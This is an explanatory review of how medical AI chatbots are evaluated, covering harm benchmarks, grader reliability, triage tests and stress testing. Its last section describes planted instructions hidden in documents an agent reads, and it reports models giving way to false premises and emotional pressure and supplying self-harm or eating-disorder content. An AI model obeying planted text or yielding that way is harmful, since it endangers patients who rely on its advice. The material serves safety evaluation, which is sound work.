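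### NOHARM: counting answers that could do severe harm

HealthBench combines danger and quality in one score. NOHARM, Wu and colleagues' benchmark, also counts the cases where an answer could seriously hurt someone. They began with 16,399 written consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. After filtering and specialist review, they kept 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties.

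Eight language models then suggested 17,278 things a doctor might do in these cases, both good and bad. Physicians merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 management options, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a particular antibiotic. Three physicians independently rated each option, which produced 12,747 annotations. Their scale ran from 1, for an action that could cause severe harm, to 9, for an action whose omission could cause severe harm. The definitions of harm come from the World Health Organization, which counts harm as severe if, for example, it shortens life or causes major lasting loss of function.

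An answer contains a severe error if it recommends an option that all three physicians rated 1 or omits one that all three rated 9. If the physicians were not unanimous, the error is classed as milder. One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving preventive medicines and then going ahead with the infusion at a slower rate.

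In *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) report that general models made severe errors at rates ranging from 8.9% of cases for GPT-5.5 to nearly a quarter for Llama 4 Maverick. One of the clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering, had the lowest rate overall, at 2.9%. The general models did best when the prompt asked for a complete plan, while the clinical tools did not need that instruction. Since most severe errors were omissions, asking for a complete plan could plausibly prevent many of them, but few patients would think to do so.

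NOHARM tests models on specialist consultations, so its results can't support Klaus and MacCarthy's general claim that GPT-5.5 gives health answers with the potential for severe harm almost one time in ten. Most questions to a chatbot are easier than these consultations, though some are far more urgent. There is therefore no evidence that 8.9% of the example service's 100,000 monthly conversations, or 8,900, would produce dangerous replies.

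A severe error is one that could lead to severe harm if someone followed the plan exactly and nobody corrected it. In practice, the doctor might order the missing test anyway, or the patient might come back when the symptoms got worse. Wu and colleagues describe their rates as indicators for this set of cases, not rates of events in clinics. The unanimity rule lowers the rates, while the grader may raise them by counting a step as omitted when an answer implies it without stating it.

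Safety needs its own benchmark because medical knowledge does not guarantee it. The first version of the study reported correlations of 0.61 to 0.64 between safety and scores on existing benchmarks. A revised version reported a median R² (the share of the variation in one score that another accounts for) of 0.62, which corresponds to a stronger correlation of about 0.79. Among the better half of the models, R² fell to 0.20. For the rate of severe errors alone, it fell from 0.53 across all models to 0.09 in the better half. Part of this drop is a statistical effect, because most correlations weaken among models with similar scores. The latest version leaves the comparison out, so 0.61 to 0.64 is no longer a current finding. The revised figures suggest that knowledge tests help to identify weak models but are little help in choosing among the best.

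### What doctors did with the AI's suggestions

In the randomised part of their study, Wu and colleagues had each of the 101 generalist physicians write plans for six cases: two using the internet and reference works but no AI, two using GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two using any resource they liked. The researchers varied the order and marked the plans with the same rubrics and grader used for the models. Complete plans scored higher, and inappropriate actions lowered the score, with mild, moderate and severe errors weighted 1, 8 and 24.

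The physicians wrote better plans when they could use AI, but they often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. In the 222 cases where they used the chat window, they sent an average of 1.8 messages, and those who sent more did no better. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 alone. The physicians were therefore contributing something the model had missed.

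Some of the omissions may have been sensible. A doctor can have a good reason to reject a suggestion, or may not bother to type out routine advice when there is no real patient. Even so, the doctors probably left out some of the AI's good advice, as members of the public did in the Oxford-led trial.

### Checking the grader model

All of these results depend on a grader model, which can make mistakes of its own. The simplest check is how often it agrees with clinicians, but that can mislead when dangerous answers are rare. Suppose clinicians judge 95 of 100 answers safe and five dangerous. A grader that marks everything as safe agrees with them 95% of the time and catches none of the dangerous answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

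κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here, chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is 0, whereas perfect agreement would give 1. The same problem arose among physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026). They often agreed when marking small models whose answers were mostly wrong, but agreement was lower after correction for chance. The study also found that strong graders came close to individual physicians but seldom declined to judge, so a team can't rely on a grader to flag the answers it is unsure about.

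On 1,410 judgements, NOHARM's grader agreed with three physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (average kappa 0.804, compared with 0.784 among the physicians). It had the fairly narrow task of deciding whether an answer contained a listed action. Graders are less reliable when the rubric calls for more judgement. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models the same answers and rubrics. On a set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians' scores 68% of the time, about as often as physicians matched each other. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched them 28% to 30% of the time. Average marks ranged from 57% to 74% depending on the grader, so two equally good agents could appear 17 points apart because they had different graders. A fixed correction would not solve this,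 because Claude was the harshest of the three on one set of cases and the most lenient on another.

Training a model improved its agreement with physicians more than better prompts did. Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller open model on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, and on three of the five tasks it matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians. Putting scored examples in the prompt instead raised agreement on some tasks and lowered it on others.

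To check its own grader, a team can take a few hundred answers, deliberately including bad ones, and have two or more clinicians mark each criterion without seeing the grader's marks. The team then calculates kappa between the grader and the clinicians for each criterion and compares it with the kappa between clinicians. The separate figures matter because, in one comparison that *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews, the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Clinicians should keep marking any criterion on which the grader fails. The team has to repeat the check whenever it changes the grader model.

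A good grader can still badly miscount rare errors. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 answers are dangerous, and the grader flags 80% of the dangerous answers and 3% of the safe ones. It flags 16 dangerous answers and about 29 safe ones, so the apparent rate is 4.5% when the true rate is 2%. Clinicians therefore need to read every flagged answer, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many dangerous ones the grader missed.

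### When clinicians disagree

Clinicians often disagree about what a good answer is. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote separate rubrics for the same patient encounters, and the researchers used each rubric to rank the same ten AI outputs. The median agreement between two clinicians' rankings was between 0.38 and 0.57, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

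Wu and colleagues included a case in NOHARM only if every specialist reviewer approved it, and they counted options with middling ratings as neither right nor wrong. This makes the answer key easier to defend, but it removes contested questions, which patients will still ask. A team can keep those questions in a separate group, accept any answer that a reasonable share of the panel supports, and check whether the agent tells the user that doctors disagree. If the clinicians disagree about safety, such as whether a patient can stay at home, the team should report the results under both views.

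### Leaked questions and developers' own tests

A model can score well because the questions were in its training data. Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases in June 2026 and kept the rest private. They then deliberately built two systems with access to the published cases and recommended answers, one through its prompt and the other through training. Both scored almost perfectly on the published cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models being evaluated showed that pattern, so simple memorisation probably does not explain their scores.

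Answers can be too easy to guess even when the questions are new. Buckley and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 50 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published after the model's training data ended. They showed it only the opening of each case, about 40 words out of a typical 1,080. The model included the correct diagnosis in its list of ten in 42% of cases, but ranked it first in only 12%. A rubric that gives credit for any mention in a long list partly rewards good guessing.

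Developers also build tests of their own products and can unintentionally bias the results. Zheng and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. To keep their benchmark hard, they removed cases on which DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored above 50%. They did not screen with a Qwen model, so the remaining cases were difficult for Qwen's competitors, which could favour Qwen in the comparison. OpenAI chose the tasks for HealthBench Professional and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the physicians' answers. Buckley and colleagues offer some reassurance, as they found no systematic tendency for graders to favour their own model's answers.

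Repeated tuning on a public test can also inflate scores. Wizwand lists four versions of the MDIA system on HealthBench Professional, all dated May 2026, with scores that rise from 52.2 to 62.7. Some of the improvement may be real, but a team that tests each revision on the same 525 tasks will also keep changes that happen to suit those tasks. Measuring how much of the improvement is real requires new questions.

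Companies can also use the results of independent tests as advertising. AMBOSS, which sells a clinical reference tool, announced that it had ranked first on NOHARM, although the differences among the leading clinical tools were too small to rule out chance. The physicians' network Doximity published its own announcement, Phull (2026), *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*.

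### Using the scores

Written tests are good at screening out weak systems. An agent that misses an emergency when a doctor has set out all the facts is unlikely to recognise it when a patient types only that he has indigestion. A team can reject such an agent in an afternoon, without risk to anyone.

The other good use is catching regressions, which are failures that appear after a change to the model, its instructions or its sources. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* found that model-written rubrics agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other when the outputs had similar scores, as outputs from two versions of one agent usually do. The team should run both versions on the same questions and count the answers that changed between pass and fail. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, an update fixes 10 failures and introduces 30 new ones. The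 pass rate falls by only two percentage points, but if the update had made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about 0.2% of the time. Clinicians can then read the 30 new failures. Even one that advises keeping a newborn with a fever at home is reason enough to withhold the update.

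## Testing advice on how urgently to seek care

A triage test scores only how urgently the agent tells people to seek care. The team gives the agent written cases, compares its advice with what clinicians consider acceptable, and counts how often it is too urgent or not urgent enough. The result can depend heavily on which cases the team chose and how the agent had to reply, even though the few possible answers seem easier to score than whole answers graded against a rubric. In February 2026, researchers reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, a figure based on four vignettes. When another group gave the same four vignettes to other models, under-triage ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the format of the question and answer.

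### Building the test

The team first chooses a scale of urgency. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, and go to the emergency department now.

The team then writes cases for every level. The emergencies should include obvious ones, such as a stroke, and ones that are still developing, such as an asthma attack that an inhaler only partly relieves. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood test results and oxygen levels. People at home rarely have those measurements, so a test that always supplies them is too easy.

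Some cases should also leave out facts that the agent needs. Hua and colleagues revealed each of their 500 cases in up to three stages and labelled the right action at each stage, which was sometimes to ask a question. On the public part of the test, models given a short instruction chose the right action 58% of the time across all stages and 74% at the final stage. The mix of right actions also differed between stages, so missing information may not explain the whole gap.

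Clinicians should set the acceptable urgency levels for each vignette before anyone runs the agent. In the ChatGPT Health study, three physicians independently used published guidelines to assign these levels and agreed closely (kappa 0.90), according to the study's peer review file. They gave 30 of the 60 vignettes a single correct level and accepted either of two adjacent levels for the other 30, which were borderline. Advice less urgent than the lowest acceptable level is under-triage, and advice more urgent than the highest is over-triage.

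Accepting two levels is fair, but it can make a poor agent look good. In this set, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" is an acceptable answer to 38 of the 60 vignettes. An agent that gave every patient this advice would score 63% and miss all four clear emergencies. Teams should publish the agent's score with the highest score possible from giving every vignette the same answer.

Researchers can test whether a detail changes the advice by varying that detail and holding everything else fixed. Ramaswamy and colleagues varied four details: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether relatives or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance. With two options for each detail, there were 16 conditions (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), and testing 60 vignettes under each condition produced 960 responses.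 For each detail, half of the responses had one option and half had the other, with the other three details balanced between the halves.

As with other written tests, the team runs each case several times. *ALLMTS* (2026), which presents an automated triage system, ran 50 cases ten times each. The researchers also tested a model with web search for comparison, and its recommendation changed between runs in 13 of the 50 cases.

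Repeated runs measure consistency, which is different from accuracy. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, tested a triage tool built on a language model for consistency by running 40 cases 20 times each, and for accuracy on 10,030 other cases from hospital records. A version of the tool with added rules gave each repeated case the same urgency level every time, but it under-triaged 29.8% of cases, compared with 13.1% for the version without the rules.

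Finally, the team scores errors in both directions, separately for each level of urgency, and reports how large they are. The better of those two tools under-triaged 13.1% of all cases but 67.1% of the most urgent ones. Nearly all of these errors were by one level on a five-level hospital scale, which is much less dangerous than sending a patient home. The version with rules placed 45.1% of the most urgent cases at least two levels too low.

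Agents can recommend too little care or too much. In Hua and colleagues' test with the short instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of the rounds that called for it, and recommended a clinician in 56.9% of the rounds where that was unnecessary or premature. For Gemini Pro, the figures were 37.3% and 14.6%. Which model is safer depends on the relative weight the evaluation plan gives to these two errors.

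### The ChatGPT Health study

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each of their 960 prompts in a new conversation on the ChatGPT Health website on 9–11 January 2026, within days of its launch. They instructed the agent to give a short explanation, one letter from A to D and a confidence score. It had to use only the information in the message and choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

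These are the results for the 30 vignettes with a single correct level:

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| Doctor in the next few weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

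ChatGPT Health did worst on the least and most urgent cases. When the correct advice was "monitor at home", including measurements reduced over-triage from 95% to 34% of responses. Measurements did not clearly help with emergencies, where under-triage was 56% with them and 47% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 51.6% is 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes. Two describe a worsening asthma attack, and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Each illness is presented once with measurements and once without. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 28 of the 32 asthma responses and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis responses, each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. In the asthma responses, it often mentioned as a reassuring sign that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

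After a reviewer asked about the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook cases (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta). ChatGPT Health advised going to the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. Across the old and new emergencies combined, 33 of 192 responses (17%) were under-triaged. The researchers ran the new cases on 27 January, possibly on a different version of the model.

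The share of real emergencies the agent would miss depends on how many are textbook cases, so neither 52% nor 17% is an estimate of it. Suppose an agent misses no textbook emergencies but misses 52% of developing ones. Of the example service's 1,000 monthly emergencies, it would miss 104 if a fifth were developing ones and 260 if half were.

#### Relatives, race and gender

The study's best-known secondary result is that the recommended level shifted more often in borderline cases when relatives or friends played the symptoms down. It shifted in 13.3% of responses (32 of 240) with their reassurance and 3.3% (8 of 240) without it. The published odds ratio is 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), although the share only quadrupled and the odds ratio calculated directly from the counts is about 4.5. The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares responses within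 the same case, and some cases shift much more easily than others.

The shifts went in both directions, with 21 of the 40 towards less urgent care, and 3 of the 480 borderline responses fell below the lowest acceptable level. In clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was 13.4% with the reassurance and 17.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that a relative's opinion can change the advice when the right answer is uncertain, but not that reassurance makes ChatGPT Health miss emergencies.

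The researchers found no significant effect of race or gender. In the same clear cases, under-triage was 17.0% for both Black patients and women, and 14.3% for both white patients and men. The odds ratio for each comparison was 1.96, with an interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the study could not rule out a large disadvantage for Black patients or for women. Repeating a few cases more times would not settle the question. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) describes 630 queries to three models about a single patient with headaches and blurred vision. That is enough to detect an effect of gender on the advice for those symptoms, but it provides little evidence about other symptoms, such as chest pain.

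#### Missing crisis messages

ChatGPT Health can display a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In one vignette about a patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same case, it appeared in none of 16 responses, although the results did not make the patient any safer.

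The researchers then tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without measurements, for 224 responses in total. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes, and never in the 160 responses to the other ten. The evidence that the banner is unreliable is much stronger than the evidence that the alerts are "inverted relative to clinical risk", as the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, describes them in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. The evidence for inversion is thin. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses when the patient had thought of a method and in 23 of 96 when a patient with active suicidal thoughts had not, but all the banners in each group came from a single scenario. A test that scored only the disposition would have missed the banner's unreliability, because the banner is a separate safeguard from the model's written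 advice.

### What changed when the format changed

According to Pulse Today, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that their tidy cases probably made the task easier than real use, so error rates in real use would be at least as high. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the test format affects the results. They tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rather than ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, so the tests lacked the product's instructions and safeguards.

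In their first study, the researchers gave five models 17 new cases. The models scored 63.6% under exam-style rules like those in the original study, and 70.1% when they received an ordinary patient's message and could answer freely. The largest effect was on one asthma case, where the researchers changed only the answer format, with 25 runs of each. Three of the models chose the emergency department in 0%, 16% and 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, but all three recommended it every time in free text. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

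The second study used the 60 original vignettes in their baseline version, in which the patient is a white man with no reassuring relatives and no obstacle to care. Six models answered in four formats:

| Format | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free-text answer | 80.6% | 35% |
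| Patient-style rewrite, free-text answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style rewrite, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time, free text did slightly worse. A language model had rewritten the vignettes in a patient's voice. A physician checked every rewrite against the original and found that eight of the 60 had changed the urgency or the content, so the researchers replaced them. Any team that rewrites cases needs the same check, or it may unknowingly compare two different illnesses.

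#### Why the two studies disagree

The first study's jump from near zero to 100% came from an asthma case that the team had written itself with the help of language models. On the original asthma vignette without measurements, free-text answers recommended the emergency department in none of 12 runs, while answers in the original letter format did so in 4 of 12. The jump therefore does not explain ChatGPT Health's asthma errors.

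The first study also changed several things at once. Its exam-style version required the model to answer with a letter and gave it background instructions, while its free version did neither. The second study varied the wording of the case and the format of the answer separately.

Scoring probably matters most. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two grader models to convert each free-text answer into an urgency level. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the typical reply told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if checking was impossible. The graders were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often marked this as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". The scale has no same-day option, so "today" and "within two days" got the same mark. Every free-text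 answer scored as under-triage on the four emergencies was at that level. When the tested models had to respond to the same patient's message by choosing a lettered option, they chose the emergency department in all 12 runs.

Requiring a model to answer with a letter can therefore make its advice less urgent or more urgent. In the new asthma case, three models that recommended the emergency department in their own words chose a less urgent letter. In the ketoacidosis case, models that gave conditional advice in free text chose the most urgent letter. Fraile Navarro, Come and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, found that the effect of format also varied among smaller models on the 60 vignettes. With patient-style messages, free text raised the accuracy of the smallest Gemma model they tested by 17 percentage points and lowered that of a larger one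 by 10. While the models were reading a case, the researchers could detect from their internal activity whether it was an emergency, equally well in both formats. The signal was weaker when a model chose its letter. This suggests that the format affects how a model answers more than how it reads the case, at least in small models.

#### What each side can still claim

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health itself. It repeatedly told a patient whose asthma attack was not responding properly to an inhaler that a doctor's visit could wait a day or two. The dispute over scoring does not affect this finding or the finding that crisis messages were missing. But the study does not support the claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

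The results from Fraile Navarro and colleagues support the claim that format alone can move a measured under-triage rate by more than 30 percentage points, but they don't establish that format caused ChatGPT Health's errors. On the baseline versions of the four emergencies, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one, so their 17% should be compared with 25%, which comes from only four responses. Each format also produced new replies, so a difference between formats may reflect different advice as well as different scoring. They have since changed "not model capability" in the paper's title to "not only model capability".

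The two groups also disagree about which answers are correct. The physician who checked the replication's scoring did not think that the asthma patient necessarily needed the emergency department. The physician's own choice of urgency level was within the original study's acceptable range for only six of 15 contested replies. The same physician rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as safe, but one doctor's opinion of a small, deliberately difficult sample can't establish that the models are safe.

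The advice "go if your ketones are high" is safe only if the patient owns a ketone meter and uses it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend letting the model ask questions, answering them from a fixed script, and only then scoring how urgently it tells the patient to seek care. This would be a better test than either format, and every agent would get the same answers to the same questions.

### Why 64 responses are not 64 cases

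The team collected 16 responses to each of four vignettes, and 33 of the 64 responses under-triaged the emergency. Responses to the same vignette tended to agree. Under-triage was 13 of 16 and 15 of 16 for the two asthma vignettes, and 5 of 16 and 0 of 16 for the two ketoacidosis vignettes. The usual 95% interval for the overall rate, about 40% to 63%, does not account for this agreement because it treats all 64 responses as independent.

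Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if responses to the same case are no more alike than responses to different cases, and 1 if every response to a case is the same. With k cases and m responses to each, the results carry about as much information as

k × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent responses. The four counts give a ρ of about 0.62, so the 64 responses are worth

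64 / (1 + 15 × 0.62) = 6.2.

With about six independent responses, the interval runs from roughly 20% to 82%. This is still too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty in ρ, which was estimated from four vignettes. An interval calculated directly from the four vignettes' rates runs from 0% to 100%.

Even if the researchers had run each vignette 1,000 times, the 4,000 responses would have provided only about as much information as 6.5 independent ones. One of the study's reviewers made the same point, writing that "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations hardly affect its output. Ramaswamy and colleagues accounted for the similarity among responses when they compared conditions, but no statistical adjustment can show how the model would handle illnesses that the test left out.

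The replication has the same weakness. Its 17% and 50% come from the same four vignettes. Its main significance tests do not account for pairs of vignettes sharing a scenario, so the three-point deficit for free text is less certain than its p-value of 0.020 suggests. The problem applies equally to good results. Yamin and colleagues found that three stronger models caught 94–100% of the clear emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%, but those emergencies were variations on the same asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

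A team can use the formula to plan a better test. Suppose it expects an under-triage rate of about 10% and wants to know the rate to within 5 percentage points either way. It needs about 138 independent responses:

1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.05² = 138.

If ρ is again 0.62, the team can get these from 138 emergencies run once each, 96 run five times each, or 89 run 16 times each. Going from five runs to 16 triples the number of responses but reduces the number of emergencies needed by only seven. A sensible minimum is therefore about 100 distinct emergencies, spread over many illnesses, with a few runs of each. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, the team would need 300 different clear emergencies without a miss.

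Tests of this size are feasible. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) used 233 synthetic cases and 10,000 real ones, though not all of these were emergencies.

### A checklist for reading a triage figure

- How many different emergencies does the figure cover, and how many illnesses? If a report gives only the number of responses, look for the list of cases.
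- Is it the share of right answers or wrong ones? The ChatGPT Health study's abstract, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center reproduces, mentions failures at the extremes and then gives 35% and 48%. Those are the shares that were correct.
- Who decided what was right? For Bontrup's 10,000 real cases, the standard was an existing algorithm, so the best model's 56.1% measures agreement with that algorithm, which may itself be wrong.
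- How many cases had two acceptable answers, and what would an agent score by always giving the same one?
- Does the report give under-triage and over-triage separately for each level of urgency, and say how far off the errors were?
- Did the agent have to pick a letter, or could it answer freely and ask questions? If it answered freely, find out who converted the answers into levels and how often clinicians agreed with the conversion. Two reviewers agreed with Hua and colleagues' grader on 95% and 85% of a sample of replies.
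- Does the mix of textbook and developing emergencies resemble what the service will see?
- Did the researchers test the product or only a model, and when? According to Yamin and colleagues, the version of ChatGPT Health in the January study is no longer publicly accessible, so nobody can repeat the test on it.
- Does anyone offer the agent's stated confidence as a safeguard? In the ChatGPT Health study, confidence did not predict accuracy once the researchers allowed for differences between cases. In Nour and Weilnhammer's psychiatric test, the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 of the emergencies they under-triaged.

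## Testing with misleading, hostile and distressed messages

In stress testing, testers search for conditions that lead an agent to give unsafe advice. They make false claims, insist on bad ideas, give the agent altered documents, and write as people in a crisis might. When a message produces a failure, they try similar ones. The failure rate therefore depends on how hard they search, and it is usually much higher than the rate in ordinary use.

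Suppose the example service's agent fails 30% of its stress tests, and messages that difficult appear in 0.1% of its conversations. Those messages would lead to about 30 unsafe replies a month. Applying the 30% failure rate to all conversations would wrongly give 30,000. The team can get the failure rate from the tests, but has to look at real conversations to estimate how often such messages appear.

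In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) evaluated Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where most of them work. On published prompts designed to draw out harmful content about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, Ash produced such content in 6.2% of replies, compared with 18.0% to 52.0% for six general models. In a review of 20,000 real conversations, they found three in which a user mentioned self-harm and Ash gave no crisis resources.

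That review could have missed cases, because clinicians read only conversations that software had picked out. They therefore also read 600 chosen at random. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash gave crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues put the failure rate at no more than 0.5%, which 600 conversations without a failure support, just as 300 emergencies without a miss support a limit of 1%. But that limit is for all conversations, and for users at risk, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 40%.

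### False premises and pressure to agree

Testers can vary how false a claim is, how firmly the user believes it and how often the user repeats it. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), for example, tests nine models on diagnosing simulated patients who hold their own beliefs with varying conviction. An agent fails if it gives up correct advice or acts on a claim that it has the knowledge to reject.

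Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, gave five models illogical requests that treated two names for the same drug as two different drugs. For example, a request might ask for a note telling patients to stop taking Tylenol and switch to acetaminophen, which is the drug in Tylenol. The models complied up to 100% of the time. They rejected nearly all such requests after the researchers trained them on similar examples and changed the prompts to permit refusal and stress recalling the facts. The study dates from April 2025, so the 100% figure is weak evidence about current models, but the remedy is easy enough for any team to try.

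Current models still give way under pressure. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbot models in conversations with a language model that played a teenager. When a chatbot set a limit, such as declining to diagnose, the researchers copied the conversation and continued it in different ways. In one copy the teenager accepted the limit, and in another the teenager used emotional pressure to keep asking. They ran the tests with and without a prompt that gave the user's age as 13–17 and told the model to put safety first. The table shows how many percentage points the failure rate rose when the teenager used emotional pressure.

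| Failure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helps with substance misuse | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Diagnoses a mental health condition | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| Gives unsuitable medication advice | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Diagnoses a medical condition | 7.3 | 4.5 |

The test needs true corrections as well as false claims. An agent that never changed its answer would score perfectly on false claims alone, but it would also ignore a user who remembers, three messages in, that she takes a blood thinner. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that when users kept raising alternatives, models became less committed to their first answer and worse at recognising a correct suggestion. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a study in which the effect of fabricated sources depended on timing. They made models more likely to agree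 if they came with the question, but less likely if they came after the model had answered.

### False or planted text in documents

An agent that reads records, uploaded files and web pages takes in text that other people wrote. Some of that text may be false, and some may be planted instructions, which someone added to change what the agent does. The user may never see them.

To test for both, the team keeps the user's question the same and changes only the document. The agent fails if its advice is less safe with the altered document than with the original. Security specialists should run this test on a closed copy of the agent with invented records.

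*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested models with falsified medical evidence, and a grader model found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers. An agent could also respond well by answering and pointing out the problem. But when researchers replaced the treatment in clinical trial evidence with a toxic substance, in tests described in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, up to 80% of the answers gave no sign that anything was wrong. Planted instructions need separate tests, because an agent that questions an odd result might still obey them.

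### Suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders

Tests of mental health crises vary the illness, its urgency and how openly the user states the danger. Nour and Weilnhammer, who ran their test mainly in March 2026, combined psychiatric problems with particular risks, such as self-neglect or harm to a dependant, to make 28 groups of cases. Each group had one vignette at each of four levels of urgency. They gave all 112 vignettes to 15 chatbots and scored the urgency level each chatbot chose.

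The chatbots under-triaged the case in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%, 95% interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time recommending an assessment within 24–48 hours. Their explanations often described the person as deteriorating badly, but gave the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait. The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. When the right answer was an assessment within a week, 80.4% of responses were too urgent. The messages had a median length of 564 words and each contained all the relevant facts, so the test was easier than a real conversation with someone who is confused or hiding something. Nour and one co-author work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health chatbot.

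Urgency is only part of a good response to a crisis. *VERA-MH* (2026) presents a rubric from clinicians that also scores whether a chatbot notices signs of suicide risk, asks about them, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and respects the limits of an AI system. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that nine models wrote before replying, and found that noticing the risk helped little unless the model also planned what to do. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it noted the risk but did not plan every necessary action, and 14% when it noted the risk and planned every necessary action. A language model sorted the reasoning into these groups, so the percentages are approximate.

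Across all topics, the failure rate in SAFE-Teen was 43.3% without the teenager prompt and 24.9% with it. The rate of failure to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. These rates are high partly because Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion for a whole scenario if it failed in any of the scenario's versions, of which there were about nine. When the chatbot offered outside help, its failure rate without the prompt was 19.9% if the teenager accepted and 23.7% if the teenager declined.

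A reply can also contain both good and dangerous advice. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated over 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It reported in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to obvious crises. But Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that models increasingly urged users to seek support while supplying what they asked for, such as a farewell note. Testers should therefore score the offer of help and the harmful content separately.

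Chatbots seem to handle eating disorders less well than suicide risk. The company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, and built a second test on eating disorders in which some users presented their behaviour as dieting or fitness. All six models did worse on the eating disorder test, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Stamatis and colleagues found a similar gap for GPT-5.2, now about a year old, which gave harmful content in 29% of replies about self-harm and 54% of replies about eating disorders. For GPT-5.1, adding a harmless-sounding reason to the request raised the share of harmful replies about eating disorders from 58% to 83%.

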